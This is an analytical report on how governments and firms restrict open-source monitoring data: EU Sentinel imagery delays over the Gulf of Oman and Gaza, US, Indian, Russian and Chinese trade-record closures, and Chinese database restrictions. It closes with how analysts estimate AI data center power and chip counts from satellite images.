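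This reply is reasonable for suppliers in allied countries, but Iran was most likely to turn to Russia and China, where American influence is weakest. Newsrooms depend mostly on American and European vendors, so pressure on allies cuts off journalists' alternatives before it cuts off Iran's. The indefinite hold probably added little security over a 14-day delay, and most of the harm fell on outside monitors.

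Some American commanders seem to share these doubts. Three days before Planet announced the hold, General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, said the visibility of wartime operations was "just the way it is" and that the military had to adapt. He wanted war games to include an enemy who uses commercial images for targeting, which he said planners had not usually done.

### The House committee's request

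On 20 July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2027. According to the committee's summary, the bill would enforce restrictions that stop imagery companies with US government contracts from "making available to the public sensitive imagery that could harm national security". The committee has also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to draft a plan for regulating these companies.

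Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* concludes that the bill would end the companies' ability to decide what to release. Committee approval does not make the bill law, and it would not affect a company without government contracts. But Planet, Vantor and BlackSky all have such contracts and could hardly afford to give them up. Contract conditions could also restrict companies that licensing law does not. A Tier 1 operator, whose images have a foreign equivalent, does not have to obey a shutter-control directive, but it could lose its government contracts if it sold a newspaper an image that the conditions prohibited.

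Vantor said it was reviewing the bill. ICEYE asked that the director of national intelligence give satellite operators "a seat at the table" when writing the rules. A written rule could be better for newsrooms and researchers than the April request if it required officials to publish the restricted area and set a date for releasing the images.

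## Delays in the European Union's free satellite data

After American vendors restricted images of the Middle East in 2026, outside monitors relied more on free data from the European Union's Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical satellites. These seemed safe from the pressure that had worked on Planet. No company sells the data, so none could lose a government contract over it. The satellites also don't need an American licence, so US shutter-control orders don't apply to them.

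Many monitors depended on Sentinel data before the war too. A trainer quoted by GIJN said the average reporter needed only Google Earth and a free Sentinel viewer to get free images. Bellingcat's *How to Use Free Satellite Imagery* (2024) recommended the same two tools for following the growth of Israeli settlements in the West Bank. But the European Union can delay Sentinel data, and it had been delaying images of the Red Sea since spring 2025.

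### What EU law allows

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1159/2013* gives users a legal right to "free, full and open access" to data from the EU's Copernicus satellites, and lets them copy, adapt and republish it anywhere, with no time limit. It also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to restrict data whose release would pose an unacceptable risk to the security of the Union or its member states.

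The Commission seems to have written that exception for sharper satellites. It assesses whether data is sensitive only if the system can reach certain thresholds, including resolutions of 2.5 m for optical images and 3 m for radar. Data from coarser systems "are presumed not to be sensitive". Sentinel-2 is much coarser than the optical threshold, and Sentinel-1, at about 5 m, appears to be coarser than the radar one. When the Commission assesses data, it must weigh security against users' interests and consider whether a restriction would achieve anything if similar data is available elsewhere.

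The EU used a different power for the Gulf of Oman. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/698* (2021) lets the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, issue instructions when the use of an EU space system threatens the security of the Union or a member state. It replaced a 2014 decision that covered only satellite navigation. The EU's foreign policy chief, formally the High Representative, proposes the instructions with an impact assessment. A committee of national ambassadors gives an opinion, and all the member states must then agree. The procedure sets no resolution threshold and does not explicitly require considering whether similar data is available elsewhere.

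In an emergency, the High Representative can issue provisional instructions alone, and the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, keeps duty officers available around the clock for this purpose. These instructions expire after at most four weeks, while instructions from the full Council have no such limit.

### The decision on the Gulf of Oman

On 26 May 2026 the United States asked Kaja Kallas, the EU's High Representative, to delay the release of Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data over part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. A ceasefire was in effect at the time, according to Ars Technica's *European Union grants US request to restrict satellite images* (2026). The ambassadors' committee supported the delay on 10 June. The Council adopted it on 13 July, a few days after American strikes on Iran resumed, and published it the next day as *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). Adoption came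 48 days after the request, so the EU evidently did not treat the matter as an emergency.

The Council said it wanted to prevent states or armed groups from using the data to threaten the interests of the EU, its members or their allies in the region. It cited no case of this happening and did not publish the impact assessment.

News reports were often wrong about the area. Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images' release* placed it in the Gulf region where the strikes were happening, and Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* said that the EU had not published the exact boundary. An annex to the decision lists the boundary's five corner points. They enclose roughly 100,000 square km between Oman and the coasts of Iran and Pakistan, and the nearest corner is about 400 km from the Strait of Hormuz. The area is all open sea, so the Council must have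 been worried about ships. The United States was blockading Iran at the time, and the warships enforcing the blockade may well have been there.

The decision has no end date and requires no review of the delay. The Commission told the news site Euractiv that the delay would last as long as necessary. The Council could lift it with a new decision, but that would presumably need unanimity too, in which case a single government could keep the delay in place.

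On 29 July the Council of the EU withdrew the text with a one-sentence correction, *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), which declares the publication of the decision null and void. The delay continued, which is legally possible because the correction cancelled only the publication. Under the EU treaties, a decision addressed to a particular body, in this case the Commission, takes effect when that body is notified. The simplest explanation is that someone published a measure the Council had meant to keep private, but no EU institution has confirmed this.

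### Bellingcat's analysis

The EU was delaying more imagery than the published decision covered. In *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, Williams (2026) identified four zones with 24-hour delays. Bellingcat, where Logan Williams is the technology officer, published the analysis on 29 October.

An outsider can detect such a delay because the Copernicus catalogue records when a satellite acquired an image and when the file became available. Sentinel-2 images come in square tiles about 110 km wide, so a deliberate delay shows up as a block of tiles that all become available at least 24 hours after acquisition, next to tiles that appear within a few hours. A technical fault would be unlikely to cause the same minimum delay in the same tiles for months. The date when the time between acquisition and availability jumps shows when the delay began.

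| Zone | Start of the Sentinel-2 delay | Sentinel-1 also delayed? | Did the EU announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Sea | spring 2025 | no | no |
| Gulf of Aden and western Arabian Sea | 2025 | no | no |
| Eastern Mediterranean, all of Gaza, parts of Israel and the West Bank | 28 March 2026 | yes | no |
| Gulf of Oman | 15 July 2026 | yes | yes, then withdrew the text |

The Eastern Mediterranean delay went unreported for seven months. It began while Planet was already delaying its own images of the region by 14 days. Williams gives an example from the West Bank city of Hebron, where Israeli forces had just demolished homes. Sentinel-2 photographed the whole city on 26 October, but the image of the western half became available only on the 27th.

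An EU spokesperson told Williams that the delay had nothing to do with events in Gaza and was meant to "mitigate possible threats" from the war, including Iran's attacks on its neighbours. The map gives this some support. Hebron is about 50 km from the coast, so a tile that begins over the sea can reach it, and a boundary between two tiles would explain why images of only half the city were late. In the Gulf of Oman, too, the delayed tiles extend beyond the area in the published decision. Gaza may have lost prompt coverage because the EU wanted to hide ships offshore. The spokesperson declined to comment when Williams asked whether the delay was related to US vessels in the Eastern Mediterranean.

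If that was the purpose, the EU could have blanked out the water and released the land on time. The security case for delaying images of Gaza and Hebron is weak because a tank covers less than one Sentinel-2 pixel, although the images can show vehicle tracks and large groups of vehicles.

### The earlier gaps over the Red Sea

Open-source researchers noticed that Sentinel-2 images of the Red Sea were missing in March and April 2025, during an American bombing campaign against the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships there. Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* confirmed gaps in several data services and found that the images appeared after 24 to 48 hours. Hunterbrook is linked to an investment firm, Hunterbrook Capital, so it could have a financial interest in its stories. It said the firm held no positions related to this story.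 Williams later found a delay in the same area using separate data.

The upper figure of 48 hours is less certain. Hunterbrook compared the archive as it appeared on 28 April and 30 April, and that comparison can't distinguish a one-day delay from a two-day delay.

Hunterbrook also matched missing images to the dates on which Aspides, the EU's naval mission, announced that it had escorted merchant ships. This proves little, because a standing delay would make the newest images unavailable on every escort day. The mission's location is better evidence of a European motive, because the EU had its own ships to protect there whether or not Washington asked for the delay. EU Reporter's *Red Sea* (2026) says the mission's area of operations includes the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden, the Arabian Sea and the Gulf of Oman, which overlaps three of the four delayed zones.

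The Commission told Hunterbrook that the Red Sea images were "still accessible". That was true of older images, but the Commission avoided saying whether new ones were late.

The EU left Sentinel-1 out of both 2025 delays, which is odd because radar is well suited to finding ships. Anyone looking for a large ship in the Red Sea could still get radar images promptly. The EU delayed both systems in the two zones it added in 2026, but Williams found that it had not added a radar delay in the older zones.

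### What a day's delay costs

Copernicus promises to publish Sentinel data within 24 hours, but for most of 2023 it published Sentinel-1 images in less than three hours on average, according to Geoawesome. Users therefore wait most of a day longer for images of the delayed zones.

People who track ships lose the most from the delays. A tanker at 12 knots covers more than 500 km in 24 hours, so a day-old image can show where the ship was but is little help in finding it. On 10 May, before the Gulf of Oman delay, *Sentinel-2 shows tankers burning off Jask* (OSINTtechnical, 2026) used that day's satellite pass to show tankers on fire near an Iranian port, one of them hit by an American bomb. If that tile had been delayed, the image would have appeared a day later, when the fires might have been out and the ships gone.

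Some maritime work has continued as before. TankerTrackers, which monitors oil shipments, counted 19 transfers of oil and gas between ships off the Omani port of Sohar in a Sentinel-2 image from 4 October. Hilotin reported the count in *Eye in the sky* early the next morning, less than 24 hours after the satellite's usual mid-morning pass. The delay apparently doesn't apply to that anchorage, which is roughly 300 km west of the published zone.

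For newsrooms covering events on land, the delay adds to Sentinel-2's five-day revisit time. For an event at a random point in that cycle, the chance of getting an image within the first 72 hours falls from about 60 percent to about 40 percent, ignoring cloud and processing time. This loss matters because investigators consider those hours the most important, but it is much smaller than the loss under Planet's restrictions, and a story that is a day late can usually still affect public debate.

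A one-day delay has almost no effect on research that measures slow changes. The geographer Jamon Van Den Hoek, whose work Supercluster describes, used Sentinel-1 to follow the spread of destruction across Gaza over months. His totals would be the same if each image had arrived a day late. The same is true of measurements of settlements, farmland and large construction sites.

Companies that build automated services on Copernicus data can design a product around a fixed one-day wait, but they can't easily plan for a delay that begins without notice during a crisis, when their customers most want the data.

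A 24-hour delay is therefore a fairly good way to protect ships, provided an enemy has no better source. The US State Department accused the Chinese company Chang Guang of supplying the Houthis with images used to target ships, which the company denied. Stefano Ritondale, a former US Army officer with military intelligence experience, told Hunterbrook that images from such alternative sources would probably be less frequent and perhaps of lower quality, so the delay could still make targeting harder. That is plausible for the Houthis, but less so for Iran, which has other sources.

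### Landsat

The closest free substitute for Sentinel-2 is the American Landsat programme, and nobody appears to have reported a security delay in its data. That is only moderately reassuring, because the Eastern Mediterranean delay went unnoticed for seven months. If Landsat is unrestricted, the case for the European delays is slightly weaker, because an aircraft carrier about 330 m long would span about 22 of Landsat's 15-metre black-and-white pixels, enough to be visible in clear weather. But Landsat passes over a given place only every eight days, so it would rarely photograph a particular ship, and US officials may have thought its data not worth delaying.

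### Published and unpublished delays

On 5 November, a week after Bellingcat's report, the Commission acknowledged that it had "restrictive measures" to protect European interests. It would not confirm which territories they covered, according to an AFP report published by Noovo Info, *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). A spokesperson said such procedures are not made public unless the Council decides otherwise. The Commission did not comment on the withdrawn July decision, and it has not explained who asked for the Eastern Mediterranean delay, what threat justified it or what would end it.

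The July decision was short, but the public could learn from it who had made the request, when, for what stated purpose and for which waters. A critic could compare the boundary with the tiles and find that the delay covered too wide an area, and a member of a national parliament could ask why the foreign minister had voted for it. For the other three zones, monitors had to work out the boundaries and start dates from the data, and they still don't know the legal basis. The spokesperson told Williams that all the member states take such decisions unanimously, which suggests that the same Council procedure was used. If so, 27 governments approved the delay over Gaza without any of them announcing it.

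In July, EU officials confirmed the Gulf of Oman delay but would not say whether it was the first, as InternetUA reported, although the other three delays were already in force.

Even a public decision is hard to challenge formally, because EU courts have little jurisdiction over foreign policy decisions. EU law on access to documents covers the Council and the Commission, but it allows them to refuse requests on security grounds. The law doesn't cover the European Space Agency (ESA), which helps run the satellites and which referred Hunterbrook's questions to the Commission.

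ESA does tell users about technical problems. When a fire at a Dutch data centre interrupted Sentinel-2 production on 7 May 2026, ESA posted a notice the next day that gave the time of the interruption and said no images had been lost (ESA, *Copernicus Sentinel-2A and Sentinel-2C Data Production Interruption on 7 May 2026*, 2026). A similar notice for security delays, listing the affected tiles and the length of the wait, would reveal little that a patient analyst can't already work out from the catalogue. It would also keep researchers from mistaking a late image for one that the satellite never took.

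## Customs, shipping and company records that governments close

Trade records have fewer substitutes than satellite images. If a government withholds images, foreign satellites can still photograph the same place. But only the countries at either end of a shipment hold official records of it, and if one of them stops releasing company names, a foreign vendor cannot simply collect them again.

### Ship manifests in the United States

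US customs publishes detailed data on individual sea shipments, but importers can have much of it withheld. The Code of Federal Regulations lists 22 fields that customs sells from each electronic ship manifest. Six of them contain the names and addresses of the shipper, the receiver and the party the carrier notifies on arrival. Customs deletes these six if the importer has filed a certification of confidentiality, which lasts two years.

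| Information | Ordinary sea shipment | Sea shipment after a confidentiality request | Air, truck or rail shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer's name and address | public | removed | not released |
| Foreign shipper's name and address | public | removed if the importer asks | not released |
| Description, weight, number of pieces | public | public | not released |
| Ship, voyage, ports, arrival date | public | public | not released |
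| Container and seal numbers | public | public | not released |

An investigator who already has a container number, perhaps from a photograph or a leaked invoice, can still use a redacted record to find the ship and the arrival date, but one who searches by company name won't find the record.

Accredited journalists, unlike the public, may examine the manifests themselves. They may copy a name that an importer has made confidential, but they may not publish it while the confidentiality certification is in force. They must also show their notes to a customs officer. If a reporter makes "improper use" of the information, which the regulation doesn't define, customs must deny access to both the reporter and the publication. Journalists who buy the data from customs avoid the inspection of notes, but that data omits the confidential names.

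Confidentiality has become easier to get. Before customs began accepting requests through its website, emailed requests typically took 60 to 90 days to process, according to International Trade Today. An importer now needs about half an hour to apply, says Sandra Schafhäutle, an accounting professor interviewed by the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton.

Schafhäutle and Gurpal Sran studied about 100 million sea shipments from 2013 to 2023. They found redacted identities in about a quarter of them, and the share generally rose over that period. An earlier abstract of their paper, *Redacted Identities in Shipment Records*, gave a figure of about 16 percent, so the estimate probably depends heavily on how one decides that a name was left out on purpose.

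The official reason for confidentiality is to stop rivals from using the records to find a company's suppliers. Schafhäutle and Sran tested for another motive in shipments of cotton and clothing from China. An Australian research institute had linked Chinese factories to the mass transfer of Uyghurs, and in 2021 Congress passed a law against importing goods made with Uyghur forced labor. Afterward, the share of redacted names in cotton and clothing shipments rose significantly. Importers that had previously bought heavily from China were more likely to disappear from the records than those that had not. The effect was weaker for companies that already had many visible shipments, because they had less to gain from hiding later ones.

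The evidence doesn't prove that any particular importer knew of forced labor, and the researchers didn't observe conditions in the factories. But commercial secrecy alone doesn't explain the pattern well, because a report on forced labor doesn't make a supplier's name more useful to a competitor. Customs could distinguish between the two motives by asking importers why they apply, but Schafhäutle knows of no process for monitoring their reasons.

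In 2022 a customs advisory committee of executives from 20 companies, including Walmart, General Motors and Intel, proposed making shipping manifests confidential by default, according to the Associated Press report *Walmart and Intel execs just advised the government to make shipping manifests confidential* (Goodman, 2022). Thirty-eight labor groups and coalitions wrote to the head of customs to object. By late November the committee had dropped the idea of automatic confidentiality, according to Green Worldwide's *COAC Rejects Proposal for Vessel Manifest Data Confidentiality* (2022). Individual requests for confidentiality continue, and they could gradually remove much of the data from the public record without a new rule.

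### Why aircraft manifests stay closed

American customs releases no manifests for goods that arrive by air because of two amendments Congress passed about three months apart. Sack (2020) explains the history in *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in New York. The Tariff Act of 1930 required every "vessel" to carry a manifest and defined the term to exclude aircraft. In 1984 Congress made certain information in "such manifest" public. In July 1996 it inserted the words "vessel or aircraft" before "manifest" as part of a law against counterfeit goods, which opened air cargo records too.

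In October 1996 a technical corrections law ordered "such manifest" changed to "a vessel manifest". But the July law had already split that phrase, so it no longer appeared in the text. The editors of the U.S. Code made the change as best they could, printing "vessel vessel or aircraft manifest" with a footnote on the repeated word.

In 2015 ImportGenius, a trade-data company, asked Customs for the public portions of all manifests for aircraft that had arrived in the first seven months of 2014. Customs refused in October 2016. In January 2017 Panjiva, another trade-data company, asked for five days of records, and it still had no answer that October. The companies sued together, lost in 2018 and lost again on appeal on 17 September 2020.

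The court found that either reading left some of the statute's words without effect. The mention of airports in the list of public information would be pointless if aircraft manifests were secret, but the October amendment would have changed nothing if they were public. The judges therefore turned to a 1996 report in which the Senate Finance Committee said the October change was meant to clarify that the section applied to ship manifests "and not to other types of manifests", and Sack wrote that Congress may reverse itself.

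Campaigners for disclosure say Congress imposed the restriction by accident. *The Manifest Modernization Act*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes it to a drafting error. The court agreed that there was an error but thought Congress had made it while trying to take aircraft out. The committee report makes the court's account more convincing. Still, the campaigners have a fair complaint about the substance, since another Senate committee had called the distinction between sea and air "unwarranted and out-of-date" in 1995, and the court could only guess why Congress changed its mind.

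Ships carried 38 percent of US imports by value, according to customs figures from May 2025 cited by CSIS. Because outsiders can see shipment records only for sea cargo, they have none for more than 60 percent of imports by value, including most of the small, valuable goods that companies send by air. They can still see official monthly totals by product and country, but these don't identify buyers or sellers.

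### The fight over opening the rest

Three U.S. senators introduced the *Manifest Modernization Act of 2025* to extend the disclosure rule for ship manifests to aircraft, trucks and trains. Carriers already send this information to customs before arrival, so the bill would change who can see it without changing what companies must file. Customs would remove passport numbers, home addresses and consumers' names, according to *A Bipartisan Fix, 30 Years in the Making* (2026), by staff of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and its lobbying arm.

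The best argument for the bill is that ship manifests are public but air manifests are not, so a company can hide a supplier by sending the goods by plane. CSIS gives an example from Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs. Chinese customs recorded $2.4 billion of exports from there to the United States in the first half of 2025, yet almost none of it appears in American ship manifests. CSIS suggests that the goods came by air. That may be right, but importers could also have had the suppliers' names removed from the manifests, or the exporters could have shipped under an address in another province.

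FDD's leading example is weaker support for the bill than it seems. The article credits manifest data with exposing $14.4 million of American aircraft parts that reached sanctioned Russian airlines by sea. The New York Times published the same figure in 2023, but its reporters worked from Russian customs declarations that ImportGenius had collected. The case shows how much a detailed import declaration can reveal, but it provides little evidence about American ship manifests.

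The strongest opposition comes from the railroads. *Railroads Oppose the Manifest Modernization Act* (2026), from their trade association, AAR, reports more than 75,000 thefts from trains in 2025, with losses of over $200 million, or about $2,700 a theft. One large railroad reported that criminal organizations already buy manifests from data brokers and use them to pick out individual cars. This shows that thieves find the records useful and that keeping them officially closed hasn't stopped thieves from getting them.

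Releasing the records after a delay would answer much of the objection, because a thief needs to know where a railcar is now, while most investigators can wait a month. But railroads have to carry military and hazardous goods, often over the same track at regular intervals, so old records could still reveal a pattern. Customs could withhold records of those shipments and release the rest. The Association of American Railroads replies that there are too many of them, moving too fast, to sort without a heavy administrative burden.

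Accounts of the bill's progress conflict. FDD wrote in August 2026 that a version had become part of the annual defense bill, as section 6031 of a package of amendments that Senate leaders negotiate before the floor debate. AAR's *FY27 NDAA Railroad Priorities* describes it only as an amendment filed in the Senate, and says that nobody had filed one in the House and that Congress rejected the idea the year before. But the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* shows that David Schweikert of Arizona offered one there in June. Inclusion in the Senate package does not make the bill law, and on 12 August the regulation still made only ship manifests public.

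### India makes publication a crime

India used to release the value of each shipment, which American manifests leave out. The Government of India's *Publication of Daily Lists of Imports and Exports Rules* (2004) let customs publish the origin, description, quantity and value of goods. Competitors could divide value by quantity to see what a company paid, and could often work out who its customers were. *Availability Of Import Data* (2026), by TPM Consultants, a firm that handles anti-dumping cases, describes this as a serious problem for traders, though the firm's own clients relied on the data.

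On 25 November 2016, the Central Board of Excise and Customs' *Notification No. 140/2016-Customs (N.T.)* (2016) cancelled the rules "in the public interest". Companies could still request transaction records from a government statistics office for a fee, and private vendors kept selling their own data. In early 2022, the revenue secretary, Tarun Bajaj, told reporters that unauthorised sales were hurting importers and exporters, according to Fortune India. The finance ministry proposed making it a criminal offence to publish such data, under a new section 135AA of the Customs Act.

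The first draft of India's law, which Taxguru reproduces, covered any information about the value, classification or quantity of goods, with or without a company's name. It exempted only the central government's own publications and those that another law required. Read literally, it could have applied to a newspaper that reprinted official totals. Parliament passed a narrower text, which lawx.in's *Section 135AA of The Customs Act, 1962* gives in full. Since 30 March 2022 it has been a crime to publish the value, classification or quantity of goods that a trader declared to customs if the publication also identifies the trader. The penalty is up to six months in prison, a fine of up to 50,000 rupees (several hundred dollars), or both.

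*Union Budget 2022* (2022), a commentary by the Indian law firm Khaitan & Co, found the final wording much clearer. That wording protects ordinary economic research but not investigators. A reporter may publish a named company's shipment only if another law requires it or the company agrees, and a company that has sold to a sanctioned buyer is unlikely to agree. The section has no exception for journalism or the public interest. It also has no time limit, so a ten-year-old price gets the same protection as last week's, even though the older price has lost most of its commercial value.

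In August 2022 the government let offenders avoid prosecution by paying 100,000 rupees, according to Udayavani's *Finance Ministry makes unauthorised publication of export-import data compoundable offence* (2022). The payment is twice the maximum fine but removes the risk of prison. A data vendor could treat the first payment as a business expense, although TPM Consultants notes that the sum rises with each further offence.

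Officials became more cautious than the law required. The statistics office stopped giving transaction records even to manufacturers preparing anti-dumping complaints, who need them to show that imports are cheap. Those manufacturers regained access in October 2022, on condition that they use the data only for the complaints and do not share it. The revenue and commerce departments also disagreed about how much data one should give the other, and Business Standard reported that sharing between them had only just resumed that autumn.

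The law didn't end the sale of customs records. On 10 March 2026 the Delhi police opened a case over the alleged theft and sale of customs data to private companies, some of them based in China, and arrested a customs officer, according to JurisHour. The government's computer emergency team gave the police a list of about 70 websites it suspected of selling the data. A2Z Taxcorp's *Data ‘leaked’ to China-based firms, Customs officer detained* reports that investigators found that a sample matched official records. If the allegations are right, a foreign competitor could still buy the records while an Indian newsroom would risk prosecution for printing them, which is nearly the opposite of what the finance ministry said it wanted.

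Outsiders can recover some of the lost detail from other countries' trade records. Section 135AA applies to what traders tell Indian customs, so it doesn't seem to cover the name of an Indian exporter in an American ship manifest. This method works only for trade with countries that publish names, and only when the importer hasn't asked for confidentiality.

### Russia's statistics and the market in leaked records

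In April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's Federal Customs Service also stopped publishing detailed national trade statistics. Its head, Vladimir Bulavin, said the halt was temporary and would prevent incorrect estimates and speculation about imports. The service resumed publishing in 2023, but only totals for broad product groups and for whole continents. Readers could see that Russia imported more machinery and that more of its imports came from Asia, but not which countries sold it which products.

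Bulavin's explanation is hard to accept, because people speculate more when they have no figures. Sanctions are a more likely motive. If a small neighbouring country sold Russia ten times as many bearings as before, a detailed table would show Western officials where to look, and the supplier might lose its access to American banks.

Trading partners' figures filled much of the gap. Bruegel, an economic research institute in Brussels, used them to rebuild a monthly estimate of Russia's trade. But these mirror statistics work worst for the trade that sanctions investigators care about most. When a trader declares a German machine for Kyrgyzstan and sends it on to Russia, German customs records an export to Kyrgyzstan. If the machine never passes through Kyrgyz customs, no official table shows a sale to Russia. An analyst can see that German exports to Kyrgyzstan have jumped while Kyrgyz imports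 from Germany haven't, which suggests diversion but doesn't identify who is responsible.

Commercial vendors kept selling copies of individual Russian customs declarations after the official tables disappeared. These typically give the importer, the foreign seller, a detailed product code, the value and often the manufacturer, which is considerably more than an American ship manifest contains. Outsiders could learn more about a single shipment to Russia than about the same goods arriving by air in Chicago. Reporters used the declarations to follow aircraft parts, machine tools and chips.

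Vendors seldom explain how they get the declarations, and Russia has long had a black market in state databases. A buyer can't tell whether a set is complete, or whether someone has removed the most sensitive importers or added false entries. Careful reporters test a sample by asking the Western manufacturers and distributors whether the sales took place. The supply also relies on people in Russia who take serious risks, so it could end without warning. A monitoring arrangement that has to work for years can't depend on these records, though they have been very useful to journalists.

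### China's customs data and ship positions

China has closed its records piece by piece, and some of the changes came without a public announcement.

| Source | Change | What outsiders lost | What they can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-level export records | end in March 2018 | exporters' and buyers' names | national and provincial totals, foreign ship manifests |
| Ship positions from shore receivers | collapsed in autumn 2021 | frequent positions in and near ports | signals picked up by satellite |
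| Wind, Qichacha and similar databases | restricted abroad in 2022 and 2023 | quick searches of owners, directors and linked companies | stock exchange filings, Hong Kong's register, contacts in China |
| CNKI | restricted abroad from April 2023 | dissertations, conference papers, some statistical yearbooks | many journal articles, older library copies |

Chinese customs still publishes much more than Russian customs does. The Xinjiang figure that CSIS used shows that in 2025 an outsider could look up what one province had exported to one country. But outsiders can no longer link those totals to a company.

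Published trade data can also omit shipments. Chinese customs figures have shown no crude oil from Iran since the middle of 2022, while companies that track tankers have counted more than a million barrels a day arriving. The companies could expose this gap only because they had a source outside customs. Much of the oil enters the statistics as imports from other countries, especially Malaysia, whose recorded crude sales to China have exceeded its production. Iran's own figures can't correct the record, because Iran has the same reason to hide the sales.

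Shipping data come mainly from the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio signal that broadcasts a ship's identity, position and speed to help prevent collisions. Receivers on shore pick up the signal within a few dozen kilometres, and satellites pick it up at sea. In the autumn of 2021, the signals reaching foreign companies from Chinese waters fell by nearly 90 percent in three weeks, according to the data company VesselsValue. The drop coincided with a new Chinese law on personal information, which took effect on 1 November. State media had also warned that foreign companies were using shore stations in China to collect sensitive data.

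The Chinese government has a reasonable security argument, because a dense record of movements around a naval port would help a foreign military. But the data came from a safety system whose signals anyone nearby can receive, and foreign militaries also have their own satellites and aircraft. Shipping companies and small research groups lost more than foreign militaries did. Satellites still receive the signals, but in a crowded harbour hundreds of ships transmit at once and many of the messages interfere with each other. An analyst can usually see that a ship reached Shanghai, but may not see which berth it used.

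### Company databases and research firms in China

Investigators who have a company's name still need to find out who owns it. Chinese companies must register their shareholders and directors, and private services such as Qichacha make the register easy to search and show which firms share an owner. Wind, a financial data company in Shanghai, sold similar information to banks and universities abroad. In the spring of 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Wind had cut off overseas clients' access to some of its data, including company registrations, and that Qichacha and a rival service had become unavailable outside mainland China. CNKI, the country's main academic database, told foreign universities that it would suspend parts of its service from 1 April.

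The companies pointed to new rules on sending data abroad. The Journal found that officials had acted because they were alarmed by American think-tank reports built from open Chinese sources, including work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on how the Chinese military was buying AI. If so, the government closed the databases because outsiders had used them well. Privacy doesn't explain well why foreigners are blocked from a register that anyone in China can search. A foreign intelligence agency can still find someone in China to search it, but a university researcher who asked a friend there to do so could put the friend in danger.

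Police actions at about the same time made that danger clear. On 20 March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that checks the background of companies and their owners, and detained all five of its Chinese employees there. In April they questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain. In May state television showed officers searching several offices of Capvision, which arranges paid conversations between investors and industry experts, and accused it of helping foreign clients obtain state secrets. Beijing's statistics bureau later fined Mintz about $1.5 million for carrying out surveys without approval.

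Capvision's business did pose a risk to the state, since a paid expert may say more than an employer would allow. The case against Mintz is harder to assess because the authorities published so little. Mintz was fined for lacking a permit, which hardly explains why five people spent so long in custody.

China's revised counter-espionage law took effect on 1 July 2023. The old law dealt mainly with state secrets and intelligence, while the new one also covers other documents and data related to national security and interests, without defining those interests. A corporate record can be public when an analyst downloads it and still fall within that wording once a foreign client has combined it with many others. Firms that used to send someone to see whether a registered address was a factory or an empty flat now have to weigh the risk of arrest. Foreign databases and mirror statistics can't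 replace those visits.

In March 2024 China loosened its rules on sending data abroad by exempting many routine business transfers, but the exemption doesn't oblige Wind or Qichacha to serve foreign customers. In March 2025, two years after the raid, Mintz said that the authorities had released all five employees. Their release didn't narrow the law, and researchers in Beijing still have no list of records they can safely send to clients.

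## How imagery restrictions would affect monitoring of AI data centers

An AI data center is easier to monitor from orbit than a ship or an air strike because it stays in one place, usually takes more than a year to build, and has much of its power and cooling equipment outdoors. The research organisation Epoch AI uses that equipment to estimate how much computing a site can do. Its database covers 99 sites, most of them in the United States, whose computers can together draw 15.7 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is probably this wide because the world total is itself an estimate based on chip sales.

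### From a picture to a computing estimate

Analysts usually learn about a site before they look for it in images. Epoch AI, for example, starts with company announcements, news reports and permits. When its analysts knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched Google Earth for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon data center in Indiana.

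A large flat roof could belong to a warehouse, so analysts also look for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building, and a substation. No single feature is conclusive. The substation may be indoors in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and a substation next to a data center may serve somebody else.

The cooling equipment matters most for estimating capacity. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat is a guide to how much power the chips can draw. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model based on specifications for hundreds of products then gives the capacity of one unit, and two formulas give the power:

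IT power = capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers alone can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to its IT power. Epoch normally uses 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

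At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. This close match confirms only the first step, the estimate of cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building 79 MW of IT power, well under half the cooling capacity, so the estimate of IT power also depends heavily on the remaining steps.

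To estimate the number of chips from a building's IT power, analysts work out which chips the owner was probably buying at the time. They then divide the IT power by what each chip draws, including its share of the server and other equipment. Epoch AI usually multiplies a chip's own power by 1.74 to account for that equipment, so a 1,000-watt chip counts as 1,740 watts, and a building with 100 MW of IT power holds about 57,000 of them. Analysts convert the count to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance, to compare sites with different hardware.

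Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In the 100 MW example, that means roughly 41,000 to 80,000 chips, assuming the chip type is identified correctly. Based on the product specifications, the cooling estimate could be off by a factor of two. But the model was almost exactly right in the two cases where the analysts obtained the true cooling capacity. In the others, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. The analysts had tuned the model using some of the same reference data, so it may be less accurate at new sites.

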